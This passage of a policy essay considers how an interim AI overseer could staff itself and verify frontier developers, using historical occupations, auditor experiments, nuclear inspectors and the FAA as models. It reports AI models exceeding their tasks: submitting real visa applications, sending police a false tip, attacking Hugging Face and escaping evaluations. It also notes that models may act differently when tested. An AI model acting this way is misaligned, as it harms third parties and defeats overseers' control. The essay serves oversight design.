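The American military government in Germany began by requiring anyone in a responsible job to answer 131 questions, and dismissing those with disqualifying Nazi Party records. In September 1945 it extended the policy to private business, where former party members could work only as ordinary labourers. This quickly removed committed Nazis, but also many teachers, engineers and clerks whom nobody could replace at short notice.

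In March 1946 the Americans handed denazification to German tribunals. About 13 million adults in the US zone registered, and roughly 3.5 million had a case to answer. Amnesties ended most of these cases without a hearing. The tribunals judged about 950,000 people and put only 2.5 per cent of them in the two most serious of five categories. They classed about half as "followers", who usually paid a fine.

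The tribunals often took easy cases first, so many minor party members paid their fines early, while more serious offenders' cases waited until the Americans had lost interest. Friends and clergymen wrote so many glowing references that Germans nicknamed them after Persil, a washing powder. In 1951 a West German law let most of the dismissed officials return to public service. Denazification had deprived Germany of skilled people when it needed them most, and many Germans came to think the policy unfair.

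In Iraq, officials didn't know how many people they were about to dismiss. Britain's Iraq Inquiry (2016) records that Paul Bremer of the Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA) expected his purge to cover the top four ranks of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party. He estimated that these ranks held 20,000 people, or 1 per cent of members, which implies a party of 2 million. British intelligence had estimated only 600,000 to 700,000 members, but British officials thought the same four ranks held over 30,000 people. They wanted to dismiss only the top three ranks, about 5,000 people, because the fourth included many technical staff.

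Bremer's order of 16 May 2003 barred all four ranks from public jobs. It also required investigators to check everyone in the top three layers of management in each public body. People could ask for an exemption if, for example, their skills were indispensable or they had joined the party only to keep a job. But in November Bremer put Iraqi politicians in charge of the process, and the exemptions already granted lapsed.

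By May 2004 about 12,000 people had lost jobs in primary and secondary education. About 9,000 had a right of appeal, and 4,600 had already won, though winning didn't guarantee a vacancy. That April, Bremer admitted that the policy "has been poorly implemented". He later told the inquiry that judges, rather than politicians, should have overseen it. According to the Middle East Institute's *De-Ba'thification in Iraq*, a 2008 law let members of the fourth rank return, but not to the most senior posts or sensitive agencies.

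Accounts differ on how much damage the purge did. In an August 2003 poll, more than 94 per cent of Iraqis wanted at least some Baathists out of office. RAND pointed out that 10,000 people left in the first three months, fewer than the number of senior officials who normally leave with an American president. But a new president has applicants waiting to fill those jobs. Within two weeks of ordering the purge, Bremer told the British prime minister, Tony Blair, that he needed more qualified staff because of it.

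ICTJ's *A Bitter Legacy* (2013), a study by a transitional justice research group, concludes that officials should have judged people by what they had done instead of by their rank. An AI overseer that refused to hire anyone from a frontier developer would repeat this mistake, because it would turn away both the engineer who objected to skipping a safety test and the manager who ordered her to skip it. The study also advises governments that lack good data to start with a smaller programme while they collect it.

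### Governing Japan through its own officials

In occupied Japan, the Americans governed through the existing ministries and kept most of the officials. They purged about 210,000 people, but roughly four in five were military officers and fewer than one in a hundred were civil servants.

Land reform in occupied Japan shows how well combining outside pressure with insiders' knowledge could work. Officials at the agriculture ministry had wanted to help tenant farmers since before the war, and they understood the local land records. Their first law, in December 1945, let landlords keep a good deal of land. General MacArthur's headquarters insisted on a stronger one, which passed in October 1946, and the share of farmland worked by tenants fell from about 46 per cent to about 10 per cent.

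It helped that many of these officials wanted the reform. Those who disliked an order could delay it or weaken its details, and few Americans could read the documents that would have exposed them. The method preserved a great deal of skill but gave up some control. It also let many people who had served the wartime government stay in office, which critics of that government found hard to accept.

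An AI overseer that works through a developer's own safety team should expect something similar. The team will probably move fast on tests it has wanted for years. It may struggle to carry out an order that delays a launch, even one it agrees with, because other managers control the schedule.

### Allied officers in charge of IG Farben

The Allies went further with IG Farben, a chemical company that had used slave labour and part-owned the supplier of poison gas to the death camps. In November 1945, the Control Council's *Law No. 9* transferred ownership of all the company's German property to the council, through which the four occupying powers jointly governed Germany. The property amounted to 300 plants, according to a press report at the time, the N.Z. Press Association's *Two New Laws*.

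Each of the four powers appointed a control officer to a committee. The committee had to hand some plants over as reparations, destroy those that could only make weapons, spread ownership of the rest, end the company's cartels, and control its research and production. It set policy by agreement, and each officer then carried it out in his own zone.

Four officers could not run 300 chemical plants, but the wider American programme for seized property shows how an occupier could supervise businesses it lacked the people to manage. The Office of Military Government for Germany (U.S.)'s *Property Control in the U.S.-Occupied Area of Germany, 1945-1949* (1949) explains that custodians looked after the properties day to day. They had to keep proper accounts, and they needed permission to sell a business, change its nature or take on unusual debts. The rules also barred the Americans from using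 anyone who had lost a post for having been an active Nazi.

This division of work would suit an overseer that knows less than the managers. Managers keep the ordinary decisions, and the overseer concentrates on a few that would be hard to reverse. For an AI developer, these might include giving a new model access to the internet or switching off a monitoring system.

But the custodians had little supervision. In early 1946 the programme had 298 Americans and 2,176 German civilians to supervise some 80,000 custodians, or about 270 custodians for each American. Officers were also not personally liable for good-faith mistakes and could not submit to German courts in cases against the military government, so an owner with a complaint had to rely on the people he was complaining about to resolve it.

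Control also didn't last. *Sovereignty Tradeoffs between Politics and the Economy* describes how Allied and West German authorities argued about how to break up IG Farben. In the early 1950s, most of the business passed to a few large successors, including Bayer. An American court had convicted some of IG Farben's managers of war crimes. Bayer's *Corporate History* acknowledges that all those who went to prison were released early and that most soon returned to senior company jobs. Whoever takes over from a temporary overseer will need its records of what particular managers did, because some of those managers will return.

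### Recruiting outsiders in a hurry

The Coalition Provisional Authority in Iraq shows the risk of relying on outsiders who have to be found quickly to staff an overseer. The Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction found that the authority never filled all its posts and that many staff stayed for only a few months. If a newcomer needs a month to learn the job and another to hand it over, a three-month tour leaves one month of full work, while a one-year tour leaves ten.

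Politics influenced some of the hiring too. The Pentagon recruited many CPA staff through an office that normally placed political appointees. The journalist Rajiv Chandrasekaran reported that interviewers asked some candidates how they had voted and what their views on abortion were. A 24-year-old with no background in finance got the job of reopening Baghdad's stock exchange. Such recruits had no ties to the old regime, but that independence was of limited use if they couldn't do the work.

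The United Nations had similar trouble even without a presidential election. In 2000 a panel led by Lakhdar Brahimi, a former Algerian foreign minister, reviewed UN peace operations after the missions in Kosovo and East Timor had needed hundreds of civilian specialists at short notice. The Brahimi Report found that the UN had no standby system for sudden demand and struggled to attract and keep good outside recruits, while its own staff could damage their careers by going into the field. The panel wanted the UN to be able to deploy a complex mission within 90 days, and proposed a list of civilians vetted in advance.

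A list like this would help an AI overseer if it included agreements with employers. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) proposes a reserve of technical experts who could serve without interrupting their private careers. A reserve would bring in people quickly, but a reservist who returns to a developer the following month has a conflict of interest. Reservists from universities, security firms and other industries would be safer for most investigations.

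### Money, pay and hiring at the AI institutes

CAISI, the American testing centre, has very little money to compete with developers. Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin, in a November commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, put its annual budget at $15 million and that of Britain's AI Security Institute at almost $90 million. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American centre's budget at $10 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains that the $5 million difference comes from a $10 million government loan spread over two years.

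| | CAISSI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million a year from the loan | About £66 million a year | €46.5 million planned when it was set up in 2024, not an annual figure |
| Staff | Less than a third of the British number | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125 people, many of whom don't work on model safety |
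| Pay | Ordinary federal salaries stop a little below $200,000 | £65,000 to £145,000 in technical job adverts in 2025 | EU pay scales |
| Hiring | US citizens only; research fellowships for some outsiders | Civil service jobs with extra pay for technical skills | Mostly fixed-term contracts for technical specialists |

If an American expert costs $300,000 a year including benefits and an office, $15 million pays for 50 people and leaves nothing for computing time. The British institute supplements low civil service pay with an allowance for technical skills, which makes up about half of its highest salaries. Developers still pay more, but the allowance narrows the gap enough to attract people who want the work.

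The American centre isn't recruiting much. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* page, updated on 30 September, marks all six teams as "not hiring at this time". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that the centre needed more resources to attract talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Such tours can work if they last two years and overlap, but much shorter ones would bring back the CPA's problem.

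An overseer can bring in experts without hiring them under federal rules. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions guest researchers and collaborations with non-profits. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a research centre outside the civil service, like those that do much of the government's nuclear research. Such a centre could pay more and hire faster than a federal agency. Officials would still need to be able to spot bad work, as they would with private verifiers.

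Political selection is also a problem. In April the government chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead the centre, but he was out after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. A Commerce Department official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. Arvind Raman has been acting director since August, as Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports.

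In October the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials onto its own staff, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. This could give testers more influence and perhaps more money. But critics told ABC News that officials might tone down findings to please the industry or the president. Keeping industry insiders out would not prevent this, because a tester with no ties to any developer can still fear losing her job.

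### Conflicts of interest and waiting periods

Both institutes already depend on people who have worked for developers. Paul Christiano, who heads AI safety at the American centre, used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Transformer reports that the American centre is widely thought to have some of the best technical staff in Washington, and a ban on insiders would have excluded at least one of them.

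American law already deals with much of the problem of past employment. Federal employees may not work on matters that affect their own finances. For a year after joining, they must normally stay out of cases that involve their former employer, unless ethics officials let them take part. There are about six frontier developers, so a new recruit from one could still work on the other five.

Shares are a more serious problem than past employment. An evaluator who holds shares in Anthropic could profit if the government delayed an OpenAI model, so barring her from work on Anthropic would not be enough. She should have to sell all her shares in AI developers before she starts. If she can't, because the company is private and restricts sales, she should work on something that doesn't affect any developer's value, such as the centre's security.

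Secondments, in which a company lends an employee to the government, create a conflict of interest that selling shares doesn't remove, because the employee expects to return to the same managers and may still be on the company's payroll. The main federal exchange scheme lets agencies borrow people from universities, non-profits and state governments, but not from commercial companies. An AI overseer should follow that rule for anyone who judges models. It could still invite a developer's engineers for a few days to explain their systems.

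The rules are weaker when people leave the government. A former official may never represent a company before the government in a specific case she worked on, and senior officials must wait a year before lobbying their old agency. But these rules generally don't stop an evaluator from joining the developer whose model she has just tested, as long as her new job doesn't involve the restricted representation or lobbying.

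Evidence is mixed on whether the hope of a private-sector job makes officials lenient. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues studied 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission and found that those who later joined law firms had, on average, pursued cases more aggressively. One explanation is that lawyers can impress future employers by winning cases, whereas an examiner who rejects a firm's application may only annoy it. Neither study assigned careers at random, so the results may instead reflect which kinds of officials firms prefer to hire.

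An AI evaluator could resemble either group. Finding a dangerous fault that everyone else missed would make her attractive to any developer, especially if she got public credit for it. But if nobody outside the company learns what she found, a friendly report may do more for her career. The American centre stopped publishing its assessments in June, which puts its evaluators in a position more like the patent examiners'.

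A long waiting period would reduce the temptation but would also deter recruits. A researcher who could earn $600,000 a year at a developer would lose that much by waiting a year without pay. The government could instead keep paying her salary while she waited. This would cost $2 million for ten leavers a year on $200,000 each, or 13 per cent of a $15 million budget. A cheaper rule would make evaluators wait six months, and only before joining a company they had assessed in the past year. They could move to a university or any other developer immediately.

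### Which posts insiders can hold

Former developer employees are most valuable where technical knowledge matters most, and most dangerous where one person's discretion decides the result. An overseer could divide the work accordingly:

| Work | Who should do it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Designing tests and reading logs | Former developer employees | They sell their shares, and a colleague from elsewhere repeats a sample of the work |
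| Explaining a company's systems | Its current engineers, on short visits | They see no rival's files and take no part in the findings |
| Checking whether staff followed procedures | Bank examiners, accident investigators and auditors | A technical adviser from a different developer helps them |
| Deciding whether to stop a model | Senior officials with no recent job at a developer | They record their reasons if they reject the evaluators' advice |
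| Hiring and granting exceptions to ethics rules | Career officials outside the testing team | They publish the exceptions |

The arrangement in the second-to-last row would give power to the least informed people if they saw only a summary. They should therefore read the evaluators' findings in full, including any disagreement among the evaluators, and be able to question the person who ran the test. Evaluators should also file their findings before they learn what senior officials want to do, so that nobody can quietly rewrite a result to fit the decision.

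An overseer with 30 staff can't hire specialists for every role. It could borrow examiners and investigators from other agencies for particular cases, and draw on the evaluators placed inside companies for extra technical knowledge. Even a very small overseer should still keep the person who tests a model separate from the person who decides what to do about it.

For some years the overseer will still hire most of its new technical staff from developers, so it also needs to train people from elsewhere. It could pair each former insider with one or two good engineers from other fields and have them run the same tests separately before comparing results. Newcomers who keep missing faults need more training. If they find faults that the former insider left out, the insider's manager should ask why.

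## How can an overseer get reliable information from a company it does not trust?

Even a well-staffed overseer gets most of its information from the company it is checking. The overseer can ask for reports, rely on auditors, put its own people inside the company or test the models itself. Each channel has a different weakness, so a developer will find it much harder to mislead the overseer through all four than through any one.

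| Channel | What the company can hide | What the overseer can check | What encourages honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reports | Anything it leaves out, as well as anything it never noticed | Dates, logs and the accounts of outsiders | The company fears a worse penalty if somebody else reveals the incident |
| Auditors the company pays | Records and systems outside the auditor's contract | A sample of the auditor's tests | The auditor wants a good reputation, but also wants the next contract |
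| Resident inspectors | Private conversations and work done elsewhere | Records and everyday practice, at times the company didn't choose | Staff know the inspector may see for herself, and the government pays her |
| Direct testing | Models it doesn't hand over | How a model behaves under test | The result doesn't depend on the company's word |

### Self-reports and the October instruction

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic test model that was only supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 visa applications. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

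The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force responded in October by telling all AI developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and repair any harm quickly. They also wanted companies to cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement. But their statement named no penalty or means of enforcement, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, a Polish report drawing on Axios. Lee and Hedlin point out in Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* that no federal law requires developers to report safety incidents and that the Accord sets no deadline for telling regulators about them.

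An order to report immediately also doesn't help a company notice an incident sooner. In three recent cases, most of the delay came before the developer knew what had happened:

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | When the developer disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide | July | Late September | Early October |
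| An Anthropic model submitted visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | Early October |

Other disclosures have come weeks or months late, some only after independent researchers found the incident, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Every report should therefore give the date of the incident, the date the company discovered it and the date it told those affected. An overseer can then see whether a long delay came before discovery, which suggests poor monitoring, or after it, which suggests reluctance to disclose.

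Self-reports can also leave awkward questions unanswered. Rep. Casar's office wrote to Anthropic a second time about earlier incidents in which its models had escaped from evaluations. The letter asked again whether anyone at Anthropic, or at its partner Irregular, had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July, and who was responsible for reviewing the logs. Anthropic's first reply had not addressed that question. Unlike a member of Congress, who can only keep asking, an official with a right to the logs could look for the answer in them.

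### What counts as a control incident

On 16 October, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, which lists ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and evaluate AI agents. It defines a new kind of event, a "control incident", in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take and that compromise the limits the operator set on the task or on human oversight (National Law Review, 2026). A near-miss stops short of this but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

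A control incident is caused by the AI system, unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target. It need not involve harm to anyone outside the company. The visa applications seem to fit the definition, although the model didn't break into anything. An agent that follows malicious instructions hidden on a web page does not fit, because instructions from an attacker still count as instructions under the definition.

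People will argue over the word "uninstructed". OpenAI had told its agents to score as well as possible on a test of hacking ability. In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to describing them as "rogue", since the company had directed them to the task and given them the tools for it. A developer could use similar reasoning to avoid reporting an incident. But if a broad goal counted as permission for everything an agent did to reach it, the definition would cover almost no incidents. Officials should ask whether the operator had authorised the particular action, such as entering another company's servers. "Significant" also leaves companies some discretion, which is a good reason to collect near-misses.

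Several of the practices would make a company's account easier to check:

- The company keeps time-stamped logs that agents cannot alter, along with the model's parameters and the actions its controls blocked.
- It plants "canaries", which are digital tripwires that raise an alarm if an agent leaves its permitted area.
- People verify the key facts of an incident, and a model from a different family cross-checks them.
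- Before restarting, the company replays the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it.

These records would let an investigator reconstruct what happened without relying on anyone's memory. The practices are voluntary, but according to National Law Review, they are likely to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably.

An overseer could also test whether a company's reporting works. It could arrange for an agent to make a harmless, unauthorised connection to a government server, then count the days until the company reported it. The company would have agreed to such tests in general but would not know the date. If no report arrived, the overseer would have found a gap in the company's monitoring or reporting that it could not have found from the company's own reports. Economists have studied a similar test in theory, in which an employer secretly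 changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it.

### Limiting liability for those who report

Hoefer points out that a candid report is useful to people who want to sue. It may describe which safeguard failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. In October Clayton seemed to offer developers little reassurance about the risk of being sued. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI systems that hack websites, according to MeriTalk (2026).

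On 12 November the task force discussed limiting liability, but accounts differ on who would benefit. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Egyptian report that draws on Bloomberg, says the aim is to get AI companies to report serious incidents. Officials asked agencies to limit liability for 12 months, and perhaps longer. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences an AI attack has overwhelmed. CNA's account, based on an administration spokesperson's statement, likewise refers to providers of critical infrastructure such as banks and energy companies.

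The second reading has better support. Under it, a bank could admit that an AI agent had broken in without fearing that its regulator would punish it for weak defences, but the agent's developer would get no protection. The overseer would still learn from the bank's report about incidents that the developer had missed or concealed. Under either reading, the task force only made a recommendation to agencies, which doesn't stop customers from suing.

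Whether relief for developers would also be worthwhile depends on how likely an unreported incident is to be discovered and how large the fine for concealment is. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a developer $20 million in legal claims, and that outsiders have a 30 per cent chance of discovering it otherwise. If they discover it, the developer pays the same $20 million plus the fine. Reporting saves it money on average only if the fine exceeds about $47 million. If relief halves the cost for companies that report, a fine above about $13 million is enough. Doubling the chance of discovery to 60 per cent has the same effect, without reducing victims' compensation.

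In aviation, NASA has long collected confidential reports of unsafe events, and it cannot punish pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) normally waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days, but the waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The government could similarly reduce fines for AI developers that report incidents promptly, while leaving victims free to claim compensation. It should not reduce the fine if the company reported after learning that somebody else was about to disclose the incident.

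### An experiment with pollution auditors

Auditors can check a company's account, but most work for the company they are checking. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from a two-year experiment at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator and reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

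Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit an audit each year, and the plants chose and paid their auditors. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

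The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
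3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors at these plants had falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, where a plant would appear to comply without looking suspiciously clean.

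Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Any tendency for better auditors to join the new system can't explain the whole result, because 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and these firms reported more pollution at plants where they had been assigned at random.

Plants under the new system then became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution. The fall came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. A few extreme readings at plants under the old system also made the fall look larger. When Duflo and colleagues capped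 the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimate shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

Only the worst polluters responded to honest audits, probably because only they expected serious penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 per cent where a plant exceeded it by less than half.

The researchers introduced the four parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began receiving a bonus for accuracy, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't assign it at random. About 30 per cent of plants in each group filed no audit in a typical year. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that people who repeat the readings might eventually collude with the auditors. They tentatively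 estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

### What carries over to AI auditors

The companies that signed the Accord are due to hire their own auditors by the end of December. Plants also hired their own auditors under Gujarat's old system. Rules on qualifications and conflicts of interest, like those California has adopted, are useful but probably not enough, because Gujarat had similar rules and still received false reports.

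The way auditors are funded is the most transferable part. Developers could pay into a common fund that covers the audits, and a government body could choose each company's auditor from an approved list and set the fee. A developer could object to an auditor because of a real conflict of interest, but not because the auditor has a reputation for finding faults.

Randomly assigning auditors would be harder than in Gujarat because there are about six frontier developers and few qualified auditors. An auditor might also need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where getting to know a client is expensive. Two or three years would probably suit AI, with a different firm repeating some of the auditor's work to check whether the auditor has become too close to the company.

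Repeat checks would also need a different method, because two experts may honestly disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough, whereas two people who measure the same chimney should get nearly the same number. Auditors should therefore break their conclusions into claims that somebody else can test, such as "the monitoring system caught 47 of 50 planted attacks" rather than "monitoring is adequate".

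Suppose an auditor reports the results of 50 such tests and has falsified ten of them. A second team that repeats ten tests at random has about a 92 per cent chance of repeating at least one of the falsified ones. If the auditor falsified only one, the chance is 20 per cent. The second team should therefore always repeat the few tests on which a release decision depends, and choose the rest at random.

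Auditors also need a duty to someone other than their client. Anthropic's draft bill would require outside evaluators to report an imminent risk of the kinds it lists to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). This would prevent a developer from keeping the worst findings between itself and its auditor. But an auditor that wanted to please its client could still describe a risk as less than imminent, so the department would need the evidence as well as the auditor's conclusion.

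### Inspectors who stay on site

An audit happens at agreed times, so a company can prepare for it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) deals with this by keeping its own inspectors at nuclear plants. It began the resident inspector programme in the late 1970s and expanded it after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Plants have usually had at least two resident inspectors. The company must give them office space and the same freedom to move around as its regular employees, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The NRC has traditionally moved inspectors to another site after at most seven years so that they don't become too attached to the plant.

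A resident inspector learns what normal work looks like. She can attend the morning meeting, notice that the same alarm has failed three times, and ask the night shift about it. An inspector who visits once a year would probably hear only that engineers had fixed the alarm.

But having resident inspectors isn't always enough. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Inspectors had been on site for years, and there had been warning signs, including rust-coloured deposits that kept clogging filters. The NRC had also let the plant postpone a shutdown for inspection by several weeks, partly because of what the company said about its earlier inspections. In 2006 the owner, FirstEnergy, admitted that employees had made false statements to the NRC and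 agreed to pay $28 million.

The inspectors saw parts of the problem, but nobody connected them in time. A resident inspector at an AI developer would therefore need outside specialists to compare her observations with the company's reports and with conditions at other developers.

An inspector at a nuclear plant can see a leaking pipe, but a dangerous AI training run looks much like a harmless one to someone walking through the building. An inspector at an AI company would therefore also need to read monitoring alerts, the list of jobs running on the company's computers, records of disabled safeguards, and the internal messages in which staff discuss incidents. She shouldn't need the company's permission for each search, because asking would reveal what she suspected.

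### Embedded evaluators

The nearest equivalent in AI is the embedded evaluator, an outside tester who works inside a developer with continuing access to its models and records. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. As of early December, no evaluators were publicly known to have started work under these pledges.

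METR has investigated the Hugging Face attack, and according to Casar's letter, Anthropic has agreed to work with METR on an independent review of Anthropic's own incidents. These investigations begin after something has gone wrong, whereas an embedded evaluator should already be there.

A promise of continuing access can mean many things. An evaluator who can use a finished model but not see the training logs is closer to a privileged customer than to a nuclear inspector. Before the evaluators arrive, each company should publish answers to some basic questions:

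- Can they see models that only employees use, including those still in training?
- Can they read logs and internal messages without asking first?
- Can they tell the government what they find without the company's approval?
- Who pays them, and can the company send them home?

Under the draft SAFE AI Act, evaluators would work for the government, and testing models before internal use would give them access to unreleased models. A developer could not end this arrangement just because it disliked the findings, as it could with a voluntary pledge. But because of the bill's 18-month delay, the evaluators might not be in place until late 2028.

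The pledges could fill part of that gap if the companies let evaluators report serious findings to the Commerce Department's testing centre. The centre could also start with a few resident inspectors of its own. Placing two at each of six developers, at $300,000 a year per inspector, would cost $3.6 million a year, or 24 per cent of a $15 million budget. That is a large expense for the centre but a very small one for the industry. Congress could charge developers a fee, paid to the Treasury so that no inspector's job depended on a particular company's payments.

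### Testing the model directly

When officials test a model themselves, they don't have to take the developer's word for what it can do, but they need to know that it is the same model the developer releases. A developer could hand over one version and release another after further training. Officials can guard against this by calculating a digital fingerprint of the model's parameters during the test and comparing it with the fingerprint of the released version. Even a small change to the parameters would produce a different fingerprint.

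A test can still miss a dangerous behaviour. A person close to Anthropic told the Miami Herald that the government had tested and approved Claude Fable 5 before its release, which came three days before the June directive. Either the tests had missed the jailbreak or officials disagreed about how serious it was. Anthropic said it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow technique, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. Officials who want evidence from companies should share their own, at least in a secure room, because the developer may be able to explain a result or fix the fault.

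The product may also behave differently during a test. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run more cleanly until it ended. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. An AI model may behave differently even if nobody programmed it to, because developers have found that models sometimes recognise a test and may change their behaviour as a result. Officials should therefore compare test results with logs of how the model behaves in normal use, which again requires access inside the company.

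### Taking trust away and giving it back

Checking everything forever would waste scarce experts' time, so an overseer needs a way to give more trust to companies that prove reliable. The FAA, for example, has long let Boeing employees do some certification work on its behalf. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, investigators found that Boeing had withheld important information about the aircraft's flight-control software. In November 2019 the FAA took back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX. It did the same for the 787 in 2022, after problems with production quality.

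In September 2025 the FAA returned part of this work to Boeing. The two would issue certificates in alternating weeks, which let officials compare aircraft Boeing had cleared with aircraft they had cleared themselves, and gave inspectors more time to watch production. The FAA had kept sole control over MAX certificates for almost six years, and this was the only task it gave back.

Boeing also shows the danger of restoring trust based on the wrong evidence. In January 2024, while the FAA was issuing every certificate, a panel blew off a new MAX in flight because workers had not replaced the bolts that held it. The mistake was hidden behind the cabin wall, where inspectors could not easily find it in a final inspection. An overseer should therefore check the production process as well as the finished product.

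For AI, the overseer could compare each developer's reports with its own checks every three months and adjust its trust by a published rule:

| What the checks show | What the overseer does |
|---|---|
| About 60 random checks in a row match the company's reports | It halves the number of routine checks and lets the company certify one kind of low-risk change, in alternating months |
| The company finds its own mistake and corrects it promptly | It keeps the same level of checking and imposes no penalty |
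| The overseer finds a serious mistake first | It doubles the checks and repeats related tests itself |
| The company has hidden or falsified something | It takes back all the work it had delegated and returns one task at a time, after at least a year of accurate reports |

The overseer has to extend trust slowly because a few good results prove little. If 25 per cent of a company's reports were false, ten random checks would find no false reports about 6 per cent of the time. To be about as sure that fewer than 5 per cent are false, the overseer needs nearly 60 checks that find no false reports. At ten checks every three months, that takes a year and a half. If the company changes how it trains or monitors its models during that time, the overseer should return to fuller checking.

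The rule should count mismatches between reports and checks, not the incidents a company reports. Otherwise, companies would earn lighter checks by looking less carefully for problems. A developer that reports 20 near-misses should gain trust if the checks confirm them all, and one that reports none should lose trust if the overseer finds an incident in its logs.

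## How should interim policy change under pressure?

An overseer that checks companies against published rules will sometimes find that one of its rules is wrong. People disagree about how easily officials should be able to change it. Some want rules that are hard to change, because officials who can change a rule at any moment will face constant pressure from companies, which lobby all year, and from voters, who panic after a disaster. Others want rules that are easy to change, because an interim authority writes its first rules when it knows least.

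Firm rules make lobbying less worthwhile. When a rule costs a developer $50 million a year, a $2 million campaign to suspend it for a year pays off if it raises the chance of suspension by more than 4 percentage points. The developer can try every few months if officials will reconsider the rule at any time, but only once every two years if they reopen it on that schedule. The drawback is that a bad rule may stay in place for two years.

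Officials will change some rules either way, so outsiders need to be able to tell a correction from a surrender. Three questions help:

1. Did new evidence appear after officials adopted the old policy?
2. Did officials record their reasons at the time?
3. Who asked for the change, and what did they stand to gain?

A company that asks for a change to an interim policy may be right, and it is often the first to notice a mistake. A new government may also change a policy because it has different aims, without correcting a mistake or giving in to pressure. But if a company asks for a change that benefits it, and officials agree without new evidence or a written reason, they have probably given in to pressure.

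### Germany from 1945 to 1947

American policy in occupied Germany is a good case for these tests, because it changed a great deal in two years and officials left a long paper trail. The Joint Chiefs of Staff issued JCS 1067 in April 1945 and replaced it with JCS 1779 in July 1947:

| | JCS 1067 | JCS 1779 |
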